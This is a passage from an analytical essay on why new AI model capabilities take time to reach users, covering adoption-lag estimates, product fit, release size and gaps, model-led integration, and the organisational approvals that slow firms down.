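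The exponential assumption overstates how many people in the slow group start early, because it makes them most likely to start at the beginning. In *A memory-based three-state model of competing technology adoption* (2026), people adopt a technology only after enough exposures or trials. If everybody in the calculation needed three such steps, with the same median lags, hardly anyone on the slow path would start in the first month, and the totals would fall to 20% and 6%.

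The formula also leaves out users who give up, although many projects that adopted Cursor apparently did. But prepared users can speed up adoption by others by showing them what is possible, as Bolt did with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

### A jump nobody designed for

The fraction of products that fit, f, makes a large difference, and nobody has measured it. It should be high when a model gets better at a task the product already uses it for. For example, the clerk who checks invoices might find that a new model reads smudged scans correctly. More invoices would then go through the next morning, on the same screen and with the same permissions.

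Now suppose the surprise is that the model can negotiate prices with suppliers. The product has no way to send an offer, no permission to commit the firm's money and no screen for reviewing a negotiation. The clerk also wouldn't be the one to decide whether the firm uses the model for negotiation. The software company still has a contract with the firm and access to its ledger, which a new competitor would lack, but it has to design the rest of the product after the model is released.

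Cloudflare needed new software to use Mythos Preview for finding faults, and Cognition had to rebuild Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both companies already worked in the relevant field, and a skill that appeared in another field would presumably fit fewer products.

The most general products avoid much of this problem. ChatGPT, Claude Code and Harvey's Assistant accept almost any request, so they can use nearly any improvement that takes the form of text or commands. But users have to discover the improvement for themselves, and even Claude Code's creator was surprised by what his first prototype could do.

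In the calculation, general products that all fit but take a median of 60 days to learn give a total of 9%. The total is also 9% for specialised products that take a week to learn, if only 30% of them fit. So making a product more general doesn't solve the problem unless the company also finds a way to show people what the new model can do.

People can take up new kinds of work quickly when only a lack of skill was stopping them. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) followed programmers on GitHub before and after they began using Claude Code. They had worked in an average of 0.9 programming languages a month, and this rose by 2.5 in the month they adopted Claude Code. They also started using 1.2 more languages that were new to them than expected, compared with about 0.3 a month before. This increase in new languages had almost disappeared a month later.

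Part of the rise comes from the study's method, because a programmer's first recorded work with Claude is often in a new language. About two-thirds of the jump remains when the study leaves out those first languages. The study measures from the day each programmer started, which could be months after the release, and a single file in a new language is only a small change in someone's work. Still, the result suggests that adaptation can begin within weeks for a person who needs nobody's approval, such as a programmer trying a new language on a free evening. An accounts clerk would need permission to start negotiating with suppliers.

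### One large release after a long gap

Recent model improvements have mostly been small and frequent. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 each led Demirer and colleagues' index for about a year, but the lead then changed more often and by smaller margins. Developers who moved from Claude 3.7 to Claude 4 within days were switching to a quite similar model, so their speed is weak evidence of how they would respond to a much larger change.

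Suppose 90% of products can use each small improvement without a redesign, and the makers of the other 10% fix them before the next release. Then 90% are ready for each release. If four improvements arrive together, and each independently has a 10% chance of causing a problem for a product, only about 66% are ready (0.9^4). The makers of the rest may have several problems to solve at once, with no intermediate model to practise on.

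A long gap also gives companies more time to build. If the glass slipper explanation is right, unsolved problems would pile up until a better model came out, and a large jump might solve many of them in the same week. Prepared products would matter most in that case. But companies have to survive the gap. StackBlitz nearly failed, and Adept lost its founders.

So the same jump could reach users quickly after a one-year gap but slowly after a four-year gap. The speed would depend largely on whether companies had a reason to keep their prototypes and tests up to date, and whether investors still believed the better model was coming.

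### Letting the model do the integration

A strong enough model might speed up slow adoption by doing the work itself. It could connect a firm's old software, rewrite prompts that no longer suit it and teach employees to use it. Models already do some of this, for example in the setup of Anthropic's legal plugins, in Bolt's agent for learning a company's designs and in Stripe's work with Fable 5.

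Kim's study suggests why this may not be enough. An AI coding assistant was named as co-author on 43% of the changes Kim collected, yet most of the changes were still late. The median change was a few lines long, so writing the code can't have caused the delays. Often nobody had noticed the retirement notice or given the job priority. An agent that watched for such notices and made the change itself could fix that, but somebody would first have to set it up and let it change working software.

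Explanation is only part of teaching users. A model can answer their questions at any hour, and they don't have to instruct a better model as carefully. But they also have to learn when to trust it, which takes experience with its successes and mistakes. Experience with the last model can mislead them, because the new one fails on different tasks.

Other people in the organisation may not want the integration to succeed. Gwern, an essayist, writes that when an employee's career depends on certain data not being read, or a department is defending its territory, it makes no difference whether a data scientist or an AI is trying to read the data. This is a good reply to the idea of a drop-in worker, because if a firm can't get value from a talented new employee whom nobody will give access to the files, it won't get value from a model that works like that employee.

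Aschenbrenner's comparison with employees is still somewhat persuasive. Firms routinely give new people an account, a manager and limited permissions without starting a new software project each time. But working hours limit how many mistakes an employee can make, and a firm can hire people one by one. Letting one model work freely on the firm's books may amount to hiring a thousand identical clerks at once, so a sensible firm would take longer to decide.

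Reorganisation takes time even when everyone is willing. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* describes the "productivity J-curve" of Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. Firms that adopt a general-purpose technology must first spend money redesigning work and training staff, so measured productivity may stagnate or fall before it rises. The new capability could be in daily use for some time before anyone can measure a benefit.

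Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. If the gap persists, a model would be much better at writing a connector between two programs, which tests can check, than at working out how to reorganise an accounts department.

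Suppose a typical user on the slow path spends 180 days on engineering and training and 360 days on approvals, contracts, trials and reorganisation, for a total of 540. A model that cut the engineering and training time by 90% would reduce the total to 378 days. In the calculation, this raises the share of people using the capability after 30 days from 22% to 23%, or from 9% to 11% if few prepared products fit. If the other 360 days were also halved, the total would fall to 198 days and the shares would rise to 27% and 15%, so most people still wouldn't be using the capability in the first month.

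New firms could avoid some of these delays by organising themselves around the model from the start, because they have no old software to connect or departments to protect. But a new law firm or accounting firm would still have to win clients from established firms, which usually takes years. Gwern describes automation as a "colonization wave" and points out that steam, the internet and remote working all took a long time to have massive effects despite their enormous value.

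The evidence so far supports Aschenbrenner on the engineering, which has become much quicker, but there is little sign that approvals have sped up too. A more capable model can even require more approvals, because its maker may attach stricter terms, such as the data retention that normally comes with Claude Fable 5.2.
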